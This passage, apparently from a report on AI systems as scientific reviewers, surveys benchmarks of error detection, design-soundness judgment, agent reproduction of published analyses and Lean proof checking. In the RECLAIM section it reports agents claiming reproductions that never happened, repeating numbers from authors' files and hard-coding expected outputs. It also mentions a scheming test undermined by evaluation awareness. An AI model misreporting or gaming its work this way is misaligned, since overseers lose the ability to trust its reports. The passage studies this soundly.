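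One of these deletions removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, they could have measured many outcomes and reported only the one that worked. Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would ask about this. But many honest papers also lack such a statement, so a reviewer that always asked would raise the question about a lot of sound work.

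Using several models helps catch errors that only some of them notice. In Litvak's test, running one model three times found no additional errors, but the general-purpose models together found 91. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, six models together found 83.3% of the errors, and the best single model found 71.6%. However, somebody has to read all the comments, and the eleven systems Litvak lists produced about 3,600 on ten papers. Many must be duplicates, but nobody has checked how many are correct.

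### Language models on both sides of the test

In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the errors for the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote those for the machine learning papers. A panel of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then decided which errors each review had found. This made it possible to judge thousands of cases, but it may have distorted the results in several ways.

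Injected errors may be easier to find than real ones. An injected error usually changes only one passage, so the correct value often remains elsewhere in the paper and contradicts it. An author who misunderstands something is more likely to repeat the mistake consistently. An injected error can also fit badly with the surrounding sentences, which could alert a reviewer that has not understood the error. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to inject 1,164 contradictions into 257 AI papers, and people who read 50 of the contradictions judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences.

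Other injected errors are hardly errors. One of the subtle citation errors in astrophysics consisted of deleting the word "Schechter-like" from the description of an earlier paper's model. The sentence became less specific but was still true. A reviewer that doesn't flag the sentence has done nothing wrong, but the test counts this as a miss.

A language model can also inject only errors that it can think of. If current models don't recognise some mistakes, those mistakes will be missing from the test, and a reviewer built on a similar model will look better than it is.

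The judging is probably more reliable, because the panel knew what the error was and only had to decide whether the review mentioned it. The three judges agreed in 93.5% of cases, and Zubeldia and colleagues found no sign that the judges favoured reviewers built on their own company's models. One of the researchers also judged 132 cases from one paper without seeing the panel's decisions, and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, only the panel credited the reviewer with finding an error.

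The panel thus counted 46 detections in that paper, while the researcher counted 41. If the same proportion held everywhere, Skepthical's 71% in astrophysics would fall to about 63%. One paper and one human judge are not enough to justify this correction, but they suggest that the rates may be a few points too high. A judge can also undercount detections. In a trial, the judge that Teo and colleagues used recognised only 87% of correct detections, so a true detection rate of 80% would be measured as 69%.

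The mix of errors affects the detection rate more than the judging does, and nobody knows the mix in real papers. Each of four types makes up about a quarter of the errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' test set. With long instructions, Claude Code found 91% of the numerical errors in astrophysics but only 27% of the citation errors. If 70% of the errors had been numerical and the rest evenly divided among the other types, its overall rate would have been 79% instead of 61%. If 70% had been citation errors, it would have been about 40%.

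Researchers also decide how hard to make the errors. Models found the errors in Litvak's first set so easily that Litvak replaced them with harder ones. The best systems in three of these studies found about 71% of the injected errors, but the detection rate depends on the difficulty chosen, so the match is a coincidence and gives no reason to expect these systems to find 71% of the errors in a new paper.

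### Flags on papers that nobody altered

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false positives on the clean copies as the share of a reviewer's flags that the judges considered clearly false, which is not a false-alarm rate. This share was below 10% for most systems. The main exceptions were the two small models and, on machine learning papers, the three leading models with long instructions, which had rates of 11.5% to 22.7%.

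Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. The judges considered 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the flags about general issues. The 471-word prompt that improved detection in astrophysics also raised the false positive rate there to between 17% and 27% across the three models.

These rates are less trustworthy than the detection rates. There was no list of correct answers, the judges of general issues often disagreed, and no person checked their decisions. Skepthical's mathematics module judged the mathematical flags, including those Skepthical had raised. The rates also exclude flags that the judges found ambiguous.

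Even a reviewer that raises few false flags may not be able to separate sound papers from unsound ones. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and the judges considered only 2.8% of them clearly false. If almost every paper contains several mistakes, finding one is weak evidence that the main claim is unsound.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers from two leading conferences and a journal. One call to the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or contradictions between a table and the text, and another tried to remove false positives. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, with an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper.

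People then examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The judges were the study's own authors, and the 60 papers were not typical, since the checker had flagged a potentially substantive mistake in each. Still, the result casts doubt on the 6.1% precision reported for o3 on SPOT. If published papers commonly contain several unreported mistakes, some of the flags that SPOT counted as false may have been correct.

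To estimate the detection rate, Bianchi and colleagues injected 90 errors into copies of five papers they had co-written, and the checker found 60% of them. If the checker's 83.2% precision and 60% detection rate are accurate, the average paper contains about 6.5 objective mistakes (4.7 × 0.832 / 0.60). Most of the mistakes it found were minor. The human judges rated 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive, meaning they could affect the results or mislead a reader. The checker gave 76 that rating, including 62 of the judges' 86.

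Counting only these more serious flags is a better way to find unsound papers. The checker raised at least one in 24% of the papers from one conference, 31% from the other and 36% from the journal. But many substantive mistakes don't invalidate a paper's main conclusion. The checker also had instructions to ignore the choice of experimental design, and a poor design can make a paper unsound even without any objective mistake.

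### Verdicts on whole papers

Many AI reviewers also give an overall verdict, which may have little to do with the errors in the paper. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open models review 165 papers submitted to an AI conference. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. The models gave every group of papers, including the rejected ones, an average between 7.0 and 8.1.

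Alharbi also injected 145 errors into 55 of the papers, after verifying that a reader could detect each one. The models found 12.1% of them, or 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check claims against tables and figures. Without that instruction, they found none of the errors that reversed a trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. When given the figures, the models detected fewer errors and gave higher scores. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures still described them.

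Both models are well behind the current leaders, so their detection rates are weak evidence of what newer systems can do. The study is more useful as a warning that a model can write a plausible review, with a score and comments on the figures, after checking very little. Changing the authors' affiliations to more or less prestigious institutions had no effect on scores or detection, so a lack of bias is not evidence of careful reading.

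Other models are too harsh. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open models judged that most of the published articles they were given contained "clear errors". One of them flagged over 90% of the articles in six journals. Some of those articles surely do contain errors, but a reviewer that flags nearly every paper is little help in choosing between them.

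The number of comments may be a better guide than the score. Nguyen and colleagues classed papers as strong or weak using citations, conference decisions and human review scores. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 wrote more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of strong-weak pairs, counting ties as half (an AUC of 0.83). However, the papers came from the top and bottom of the range, which made them easier to tell apart, and a highly cited paper can be unsound. Teo and colleagues also confirm that authors can still manipulate AI reviewers into giving favourable reviews.

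### From a changed number to a missing control

To review alignment research, an AI reviewer would have to find wrong assumptions, missing controls and overstated conclusions, but these studies mostly test for other errors. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls and the adequacy of experiments because there is often no agreed correct answer. Only two of the errors in SPOT concern experimental setup.

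Models that are better at finding changed numbers may also be better at judging designs. GPT-5.5 found more errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro in all four of Zubeldia and colleagues' categories, with every prompt. This suggests that a more capable model is better at reviewing in general.

But a reviewer can also get better at finding numerical errors without getting much better at finding general issues. In astrophysics, replacing the one-sentence prompt with the 471-word one raised Claude Code's detection of numerical errors from 42% to 89%, while its detection of general issues fell from 44% to 33%. Gemini's results changed in the same directions. In machine learning, Claude Code's detection of numerical errors rose from 42% to 91%, while its detection of general issues rose only from 56% to 62%. A developer who improved a reviewer by measuring how many changed numbers it found could therefore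 make it only slightly better, or even worse, at finding other errors.

Finding one error is also weak evidence that a reviewer has read the rest of the paper carefully. Zubeldia and colleagues found that a system that had caught one injected error in a paper was not noticeably more likely to catch another in the same paper.

Finding these flaws also takes different skills. A reviewer can find a changed number by comparing two passages or redoing a calculation, but to find an overreaching conclusion it has to compare the conclusion with the results, both of which are in the paper, and judge how much the results support. The tests of faulty reasoning measure a similar skill, but their detection rates range from almost nothing to 68%.

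To find a missing control, a reviewer has to think of another explanation for the result and then notice that the paper does not rule it out. It cannot do this by comparing two passages. Litvak's deletions are the closest test of this ability, and all the errors that every system missed were deletions. Real missing controls may be even harder to find, because most papers in a field contain the kind of information that Litvak removed, so a model could learn to expect it.

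A paper can be consistent and still rest on a wrong assumption. In a paper based on `scheming_test.py`, the numbers, citations and abstract could all be correct, and the conclusion would follow from the assumption that the model could not tell it was being tested. A reviewer could find every contradiction in the benchmarks described here and still pass this paper, because it contains no contradictions.

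## Judging whether a study's design can support its conclusion

The flaw in `scheming_test.py` is in the experiment's design. An author can correct a local mistake, such as a wrong number in a table, and the conclusion may well survive. But if the experiment could not have shown what the paper claims, someone has to run a different one.

Several design flaws are common in machine learning studies. Test data may have leaked into training, so the model has already seen some of the answers. A new method may be compared only with a badly tuned baseline. A metric may also fail to measure what it should, as when an AI judge meant to score honesty gives higher scores to longer answers.

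Suppose a team builds a detector for deceptive answers. The team writes 1,000 questions in five wordings each and collects a model's 5,000 answers. The model lies in response to half of the questions, whatever the wording. The team trains the detector on 4,000 answers chosen at random and tests it on the other 1,000. The chance that a test question's other four wordings all ended up in the test set too is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so the detector has almost always been trained on the same question. Because of this leak, a detector that only memorizes which questions the model lies about will score nearly 100% on the test, but about 50% on new questions.

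Every number in the paper could be right, so a reviewer would not find the leak by comparing them. The reviewer has to realize that a random split can put different wordings of the same question in both the training and test sets. The fix is to keep all five wordings of each question on the same side of the split and retrain the detector.

### Proposals without their results

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can judge a study's design before anyone runs the experiment. Ho and colleagues began with 35,209 papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers score soundness separately from overall merit. They kept only papers whose reviewers broadly agreed and whose average soundness score was either 3 or more, which they labelled high, or 2 or less, which they labelled low. A language model then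 extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, 641 high and 458 low.

Twelve models classified each proposal. With a standard prompt, they passed an average of 74.0% of the low-soundness proposals and 91.8% of the high-soundness ones. A strict prompt, with instructions to answer "low" unless the proposal was clearly rigorous, reduced these rates to 19.9% and 36.2%.

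One can picture a model as giving each proposal a mark and passing those above some threshold. A strict prompt raises the threshold, so the model rejects more proposals, both good and bad. To find out whether it has also become better at telling them apart, one can take the percentage of bad proposals it rejects (the detection rate) and subtract the percentage of good ones it rejects (the false-alarm rate). A reviewer that flags at random scores 0, however many proposals it flags, and a perfect one scores 100.

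Standard prompt: 26.0 + 91.8 − 100 = 17.8

Strict prompt: 80.1 + 36.2 − 100 = 16.3

On average, then, the strict prompt made the models reject more proposals without making them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Suppose the models screen 1,000 proposals, half of them unsound. With the standard prompt, they pass 829, of which 45% are unsound. With the strict prompt, they pass about 280, of which 35% are unsound, and they reject 319 of the 500 sound proposals.

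The table of discrimination scores shows large differences between models, which the average hides. The last two columns use a different set of labels, from experts who read 327 of the proposals.

| Model | All proposals: standard | Strict | Expert labels: standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | 0.0 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 13.2 | 43.4 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.4 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
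| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.8 | 36.8 | 26.3 | 33.2 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 1.4 | 15.4 | 5.4 | 30.0 |
| Average of all 12 | 17.8 | 16.3 | 26.3 | 17.5 |

Some models did discriminate better with the strict prompt. Gemini 3 Flash gained the most on the full set, from 17.8 to 36.8, and also gained against the expert labels. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 25.4 to 38.6, the highest score with the strict prompt, but its gain disappears on the 327 proposals that the experts read. With the original labels, its score on those proposals falls from 30.5 to 22.6, so the gain seems to depend on which proposals are in the sample. GPT-5.4 did best with the standard prompt on the full set but rejected every proposal with the strict one. A developer would have to test each combination of model and prompt.

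The average model also did worse than a simple cutoff based on the proposal's length, which scored 21.8. Ho and colleagues used the labels to set the cutoff, which gives it a small advantage.

The models do detect gross flaws. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measures in 100 good proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Subtler flaws may get through because a model gives them too little weight. One proposal described a speech system that trains on sound and video but needs only one of them in use. It claimed the system would be more accurate than one trained on sound alone and need less computation than one using both. It listed only measures of accuracy, so the planned experiments could not support the claim about computation. GPT-5.4 pointed this out and still passed the proposal. The ICLR reviewers had mainly objected to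 unfair comparisons and missing analyses, so the models may have overlooked those flaws too.

### How far reviewers' scores can serve as truth

The ICLR labels are an imperfect standard. Reviewers read whole papers, so disappointing results may have lowered their soundness scores, but those results were hidden from the models. The standard prompt is also a problem because it defines "low" partly as a weak contribution with a vague or trivial hypothesis, and a study can test a trivial hypothesis soundly.

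The expert labels address the first problem. Twelve machine-learning researchers judged the 327 proposals from the same text that the models saw, with one researcher per proposal. Based on the published percentages, the experts agreed with the ICLR label on 260 proposals, or 80%, compared with about 56% by chance. Most disagreements were over proposals that ICLR reviewers had rated highly. The experts considered 50 of these 119 proposals unsound, perhaps because a full paper answers questions that a summary of the plan leaves open.

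The main finding also holds under the experts' labels, since the models passed 65% of the proposals that the experts considered unsound. If we treat the ICLR labels as a reviewer's verdicts and the experts' judgments as the truth, the ICLR reviewers score 59 for discrimination and the best model about 43. This comparison is rough, and it gives the ICLR reviewers an advantage because they saw the whole paper and the sample excludes papers on which they disagreed.

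### Sound designs and flawed copies

Another approach is to insert a flaw deliberately, so that its presence doesn't depend on a reviewer's score. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from prominent machine-learning papers and had a language model add one design flaw to a copy of each. The model might give one method more tuning than its rival, or replace the measure with one that doesn't match the claim. The edit typically changed about 2% of the text. Another model then had to choose the sounder of the two designs. This comparison requires only that the original be better than its copy, not that it be perfect.

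This test includes newer models. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs. A pair counted only if the model chose correctly with the designs in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Fable 5 did about as well, while Opus 4.6 scored 43%. Models have therefore become considerably better at judging designs than those Ho and colleagues tested, although Opus 4.6 also wrote the flaws, so its score may not be typical.

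A real reviewer sees a flawed design without a sound version to compare it with. When Opus 5 rated each design separately from 0 to 100, it rated the original higher in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%. No model did better. Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that were easy for a panel of models, so the rate on all such flaws would probably be higher.

The labels are imperfect here too. People with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample of the pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from the results that 86% of all pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. A judge that got all of those right and guessed on the rest would score about 93%. In most of the pairs they rejected, the checkers agreed that the edit had changed the method but considered the new version a legitimate alternative or a trade-off. This suggests that even specialists who know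 what to look for can disagree about whether a design is flawed.

The models' explanations show some of the ways they go wrong. One model noticed that a design leaked information but preferred it because the proposal disclosed the leak. Another objected to leaving failed runs out of a success rate when it read the sound design first, but praised the same choice when it read the flawed design first. Models also accepted flaws because they matched common practice. Telling two of the models that one design contained a flaw improved their accuracy on difficult pairs, and naming the type of flaw improved it further. Naming the type helps only if somebody already knows which type to look for, as with the prompts that listed common errors.

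### How far human reviewers agree

AI reviewers could be unreliable and still be no worse than human reviewers. The organisers of the NeurIPS conference have twice measured how consistent human review is by sending about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees.

In 2014 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (26%). Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, later divided the variation in reviewers' scores into three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in a paper, each reviewer's harshness, and each reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After removing harshness, they attributed half of the remaining variation to personal opinion.

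The second experiment gave similar results on a larger sample. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23%). Committees deciding at random with the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35%. About half of the papers that one committee accepted (50.6%) were rejected by the other. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.59.

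These figures cover overall merit, including novelty and importance, so they don't measure how often reviewers disagree about soundness. When committee members reconsidered the disputed papers, 48% of their responses described a borderline case with no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The organisers considered four papers fatally flawed and rejected them, although one committee had accepted each. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

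Low agreement between committees limits how well any AI reviewer can match one committee's decisions, but committees could also agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by counting references. The ICLR labels are probably more consistent than the NeurIPS decisions because they average several soundness scores and exclude disputed papers, but the reviewers could still all miss the same leak.

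### Experts compare AI and human criticisms

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026) compared the individual criticisms in reviews instead of the verdicts. It covered 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, in fields from particle physics to health. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the journals' reviewers and from three AI reviewers, which could also inspect the papers' code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it.

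| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Paper's lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically significant, while the other two models are indistinguishable from the top-rated human. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, while human reviewers made about nine on average. Kim and colleagues consider this limit a stricter test for the AI. It could also inflate the AI reviewers' scores, because a reviewer limited to five points may leave out the minor ones, which lower a human's average.

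The ratings measure the quality of the reviewers' criticisms, not how many flaws they missed. The best evidence on misses is the share of the human reviewers' correct, significant and well-supported criticisms that the AI reviewers also made. One AI reviewer made 36% of them, and all three together made 59%. In a later, automated version of this comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 matched 39% of such criticisms, hardly more than Opus 4.5. Human reviewers miss a lot too. Counting criticisms of every quality, a second human reviewer made only 26% of the first one's criticisms, and an AI reviewer made 27%.

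About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. But when Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from two different AI reviewers, about 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. A panel of three AI reviewers would therefore offer less varied criticism than a human panel. For these reasons, Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers complement human ones and should not replace them.

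The study is partly relevant to soundness, because many of the criticisms concern methods and evidence, and specialists checked whether those criticisms were correct. But the specialists did not judge whether each paper's conclusion followed from its design. All 82 papers were eventually published, so the sample probably contains few whose main claim is hopeless, and it cannot show how often an AI reviewer would pass such a paper.

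Some judgments also depend on what a field considers normal. The scientists complained most often that the AI reviewers ignored such norms. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that the collaboration keeps internal. GPT-5.2 may have lacked knowledge of physics in this case, but a field can also accept a bad design as normal. Ebadian and colleagues found that models made the opposite mistake and excused a flaw because it was common practice. A reviewer needs to know a field's conventions and judge whether each one is justified.

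### An AI review for every paper

In the largest trial, the organisers of AAAI-26, an AI conference, added one AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so the trial produced no AI verdicts to compare with the committee's decisions.

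The evidence from the conference is a voluntary survey of authors and committee members, with 5,834 responses. Some 54% of the responses about AI reviews called them useful, and 20% disagreed. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors. But they thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors of their own and made too much of minor issues. Among committee members, 49% said the AI review had missed points that a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed.

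These answers measure how useful the reviews seemed. Nobody checked whether the technical errors that impressed the respondents were real, and an author may find a review useful because it suggests clearer figures, even if it misses a test set leak. The respondents were also self-selected. Only about 2,000 responses concerned AI reviews, so they cover fewer than one in eleven of the papers. Biswas and colleagues separately tested the system on papers with injected errors, and it found 64% of them, but that is weak evidence of how well it handled the flaws in the actual submissions.

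A correct objection makes a difference only if it influences someone. Only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 56% said it had not. The survey can't distinguish members who rightly ignored a trivial comment from those who ignored a serious flaw. To find out, the organisers could ask specialists to check a random sample of the objections, as Kim and colleagues did, and then see what the committee decided about the papers whose designs were flawed.

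## Re-running analyses and checking proofs by machine

Specialists can disagree about whether a study's design is flawed, but they have less to argue about once the analysis has been rerun. If a paper reports that a training method cut a model's lies by 48%, and its own code gives 31%, then the reported figure is wrong, whatever the reviewer thinks of the field's conventions. Anyone with the same files can get the same result, so the verdict depends much less on how carefully the reviewer read.

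The errors a rerun can catch depend on how much of the work the reviewer repeats. Running the original script can expose a number copied wrongly into a table or left over from an earlier version of the data. It won't expose a bug in the script, such as counting unanswered questions as honest answers, because the same bug will produce the published figure again. A reviewer who writes new code from the paper's description would get a different figure and could look for the reason.

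### How often people get the published numbers

The SCORE programme measured how often human analysts can reproduce published claims. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues count a claim as precisely reproduced if every statistic comes out as reported, and as approximately reproduced if every statistic is within 15% of the original and any p-value is within 0.05. The second rule is lenient enough that a claim would still pass if its coefficient fell from 0.40 to 0.35 and its p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.07, even though the result would no longer be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

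Analysts could not test most papers at all. Data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers in the sample, ranging from 54% in political science to 3% in education. The Center for Open Science reports these results for the 143 papers that analysts tested:

| Papers | At least approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| All 143 | 74% | 54% |
| Authors shared data and code | 91% | 77% |
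| Analysts rebuilt the dataset from public sources | 38% | 11% |

To rebuild a dataset, analysts had to retrieve the source data, such as census records, and prepare it as the paper described. A result that doesn't match the paper's may mean only that the analyst guessed wrong about an undocumented step. A mismatch is stronger evidence against the paper when the analyst had the authors' own data and code.

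The 91% might not hold if every author had to share, because authors who share may keep better records than those who don't. Analysts who run shared code also repeat its bugs. But an organisation that employs AI researchers could automatically save the code, data and logs of every experiment, which would remove the main obstacle that SCORE met.

For SCORE's robustness study, a team led by Balazs Aczel gave each of 100 papers to at least five analysts, who had the same data and question but chose their own methods. Only 34% of their reanalyses gave an effect within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. The share within 0.20 was 57%. The analysts matched the original conclusion more often, in 74% of the reanalyses. In 24% they found no effect or could not tell, and in 2% they found the opposite.

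It is therefore normal for a competent analyst's new analysis to give a somewhat different number, and the difference is weak evidence of a mistake. A failure by four out of five analysts to find the effect is more serious, because the claim then depends on a choice that most of them would not have made.

### A language model as the analyst

In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had language models reanalyse 180 published studies from the SCORE collection. For each study, Claude Opus 4.7 received the claim as a plain sentence, the data and the full paper, but not the original analysis code. It had to choose an analysis, write and run the code, and report the statistic and whether the data supported the claim. The researchers told it not to copy statistics from the paper. The model analysed each study five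 times from scratch, and the researchers averaged the five effect sizes and took the majority conclusion.

For 11 studies, none of the five attempts produced a usable effect size. The table covers the other 169 studies and, separately, the 82 that human analysts had also reanalysed.

| Result | Claude, 169 studies | Claude, 82 studies | Human analysts, same 82 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the original | 80% | 95% | 83% |
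| Effect within 0.05 of the original | 24% | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 of the original | 50% | 65% | 66% |

The human figures differ from those in the robustness study partly because they combine the analysts' results for each study. Claude did worse on the full set, where the original data were more often missing and it had to use data from a later replication. A different result from replication data may reflect the new participants rather than an error. On the full set, GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.1 matched the original conclusions about as often as Claude (81% and 83%) and came within 0.05 of the original effect somewhat more often (34% and 31%).

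Holtdirk and colleagues warn that the 95% and 83% figures don't prove that the model is the better analyst. The human analysts could take any defensible approach, while the model may have stayed closer to the paper's approach. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with those of the human analysts.

Agreeing with the authors so often could even be a weakness in a reviewer. The human analysts did not confirm the original conclusion in about 14 of the 82 studies, and the model did not confirm it in about four. The model must therefore have confirmed the conclusion in at least ten studies where the human analysts did not. Some of those ten claims may be sound but were tested by the analysts in an unhelpful way, and others may be fragile, but nobody has established which are which.

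These agreement rates do not measure how well AI detects unsound claims, because nobody knows which of the 180 claims are unsound. A program that always answered "supported" would have matched every original conclusion. A better test would include papers whose results are known not to hold up. REPRO-Bench, which *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes, deliberately mixes social science papers with strong and weak reproducibility, and an agent has to rate each from 1 to 4.

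The model also seems to have relied little on the papers' descriptions of their methods. Its effect sizes came within 0.05 of the original for 24% of studies when it had the full paper and 22% when it had only the abstract. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that it worked mainly from the claim and the structure of the data. If so, it was testing whether the claim is robust more than whether the original analysis was correct, and it could confirm a claim without noticing a bug in that analysis.

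However, its results were fairly insensitive to the prompt. Asking the model to be supportive or sceptical of the claim changed the share of effects within 0.05 by only four percentage points. In Ho and colleagues' test, where models only read proposals, a strict prompt made GPT-5.4 reject every one. This is some evidence that a verdict depends less on the reviewer's attitude when the reviewer has to run an analysis. The studies may have been in the models' training data, although Holtdirk and colleagues looked for signs of copying and found none.

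The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents reproduced social science results without the authors' code. The share of coefficients with the correct sign ranged from 75% to 91%, and both extremes came from GPT-5.4 running in different agent software. The strongest models matched more than 40% of the coefficients and standard errors to every digit reported in the original paper.

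### Rebuilding machine-learning results

When authors release working code, agents can now almost always run it. CORE-Bench tests this on papers from computer science, social science and medicine. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that the best agent reached 100% accuracy on a corrected version of the benchmark, and that the next four each reached 97.4%.

CORE-Bench includes only papers whose results had been reproduced. An agent that fails on one has cast doubt on a reproducible result, so the benchmark measures something like a false-alarm rate. Because it has no irreproducible papers, it can't show how often an agent would notice that a paper's results cannot be reproduced.

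In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce results from 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers using whatever each paper's authors had released. For each paper, they chose one result in advance, from the least resource-intensive experiment that still supported the central claim. For one paper, the agent had to come within a set tolerance of 79.42% accuracy on an image-classification test. A separate language model graded each run from its logs and outputs.

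Salunkhe and colleagues found that the best agent reproduced 41% of papers released with code, data and the trained model. The best rate was 27% when the trained model was missing and the agent had to do the training itself, and 15% when the code was missing. They cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers (64%) without using the authors' code, though those were different papers. They tested three open models and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 but left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so their rates probably understate what the leading models can do.

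Many of the failures were clearly the agents' fault. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent rebuilt the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, and in 38 it measured the wrong released file or model. Another 76 runs are harder to interpret, because the agent carried out the experiment faithfully and still missed the target. The cause could be a subtle mistake by the agent, random variation or an error in the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell which it was, because nobody had repeated the experiments by hand on the same computers.

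A failed reproduction by such an agent is therefore weak evidence against a paper. Suppose 80 of 100 papers are reproducible, and an agent reproduces 40% of those and none of the other 20. It fails on 68 papers, of which 48 are reproducible. Only 29% of its failures are on papers that can't be reproduced, not much more than the 20% expected from picking papers at random.

Every success in this example is genuine, but real agents also report successes that never happened. In the RECLAIM runs, the agents claimed 128 reproductions, and the grader confirmed 73. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43, of which at most ten were real. In nine runs, the agent repeated a number that came with the authors' files. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes related behavior in leading models, such as writing the expected output directly into the code. Redoing the work loses its advantage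 if the reviewer's only evidence of the outcome is the agent's own report. A person or another program has to trace the number back to the run that produced it.

### What a proof checker guarantees

In mathematics, a machine can check every step of an argument. In the programming language Lean, an author writes both a theorem and its proof in formal notation. Lean's core program, the kernel, then verifies that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. If a step needs x + y but the lines before it give x − y, the proof fails. Confident or fluent writing doesn't affect the result, which is useful when the author is a language model.

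Passing this check is very strong evidence that a proof is valid. Failing it, or not being checked at all, is much weaker evidence of an error, because someone first has to translate the proof into Lean and may not have finished.

A proof can pass Lean's check and still fail to establish its theorem. An author can leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, and Lean will accept whatever depends on it. An author can also assume part of what needed proof by adding it as an axiom. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, explains that a command listing the axioms behind a theorem exposes any that the author added. The kernel itself can also have bugs, and Lean's developers published an account of one in August 2026.

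Someone also has to run the check, which can require a large computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to run Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof was 13 million lines long, and the blogger's own machine ran out of memory. Running the proof took a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

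No command can settle whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but covers the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, although no proof of it would pass.

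A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because a proof can then pass. Suppose an author accidentally assumes that a number is both even and odd. No such number exists, so any conclusion about it follows. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would have no bearing on the problem the author meant to solve.

An expert can usually compare a short statement with the original quickly, without reading the proof, which saves a lot of time when the proof runs to millions of lines. But some statements depend on long chains of definitions. Axiom, a company, has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement of that theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November 2026, Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. According to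 Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. A mistake in a definition would often make such a theorem false, and so impossible to prove.

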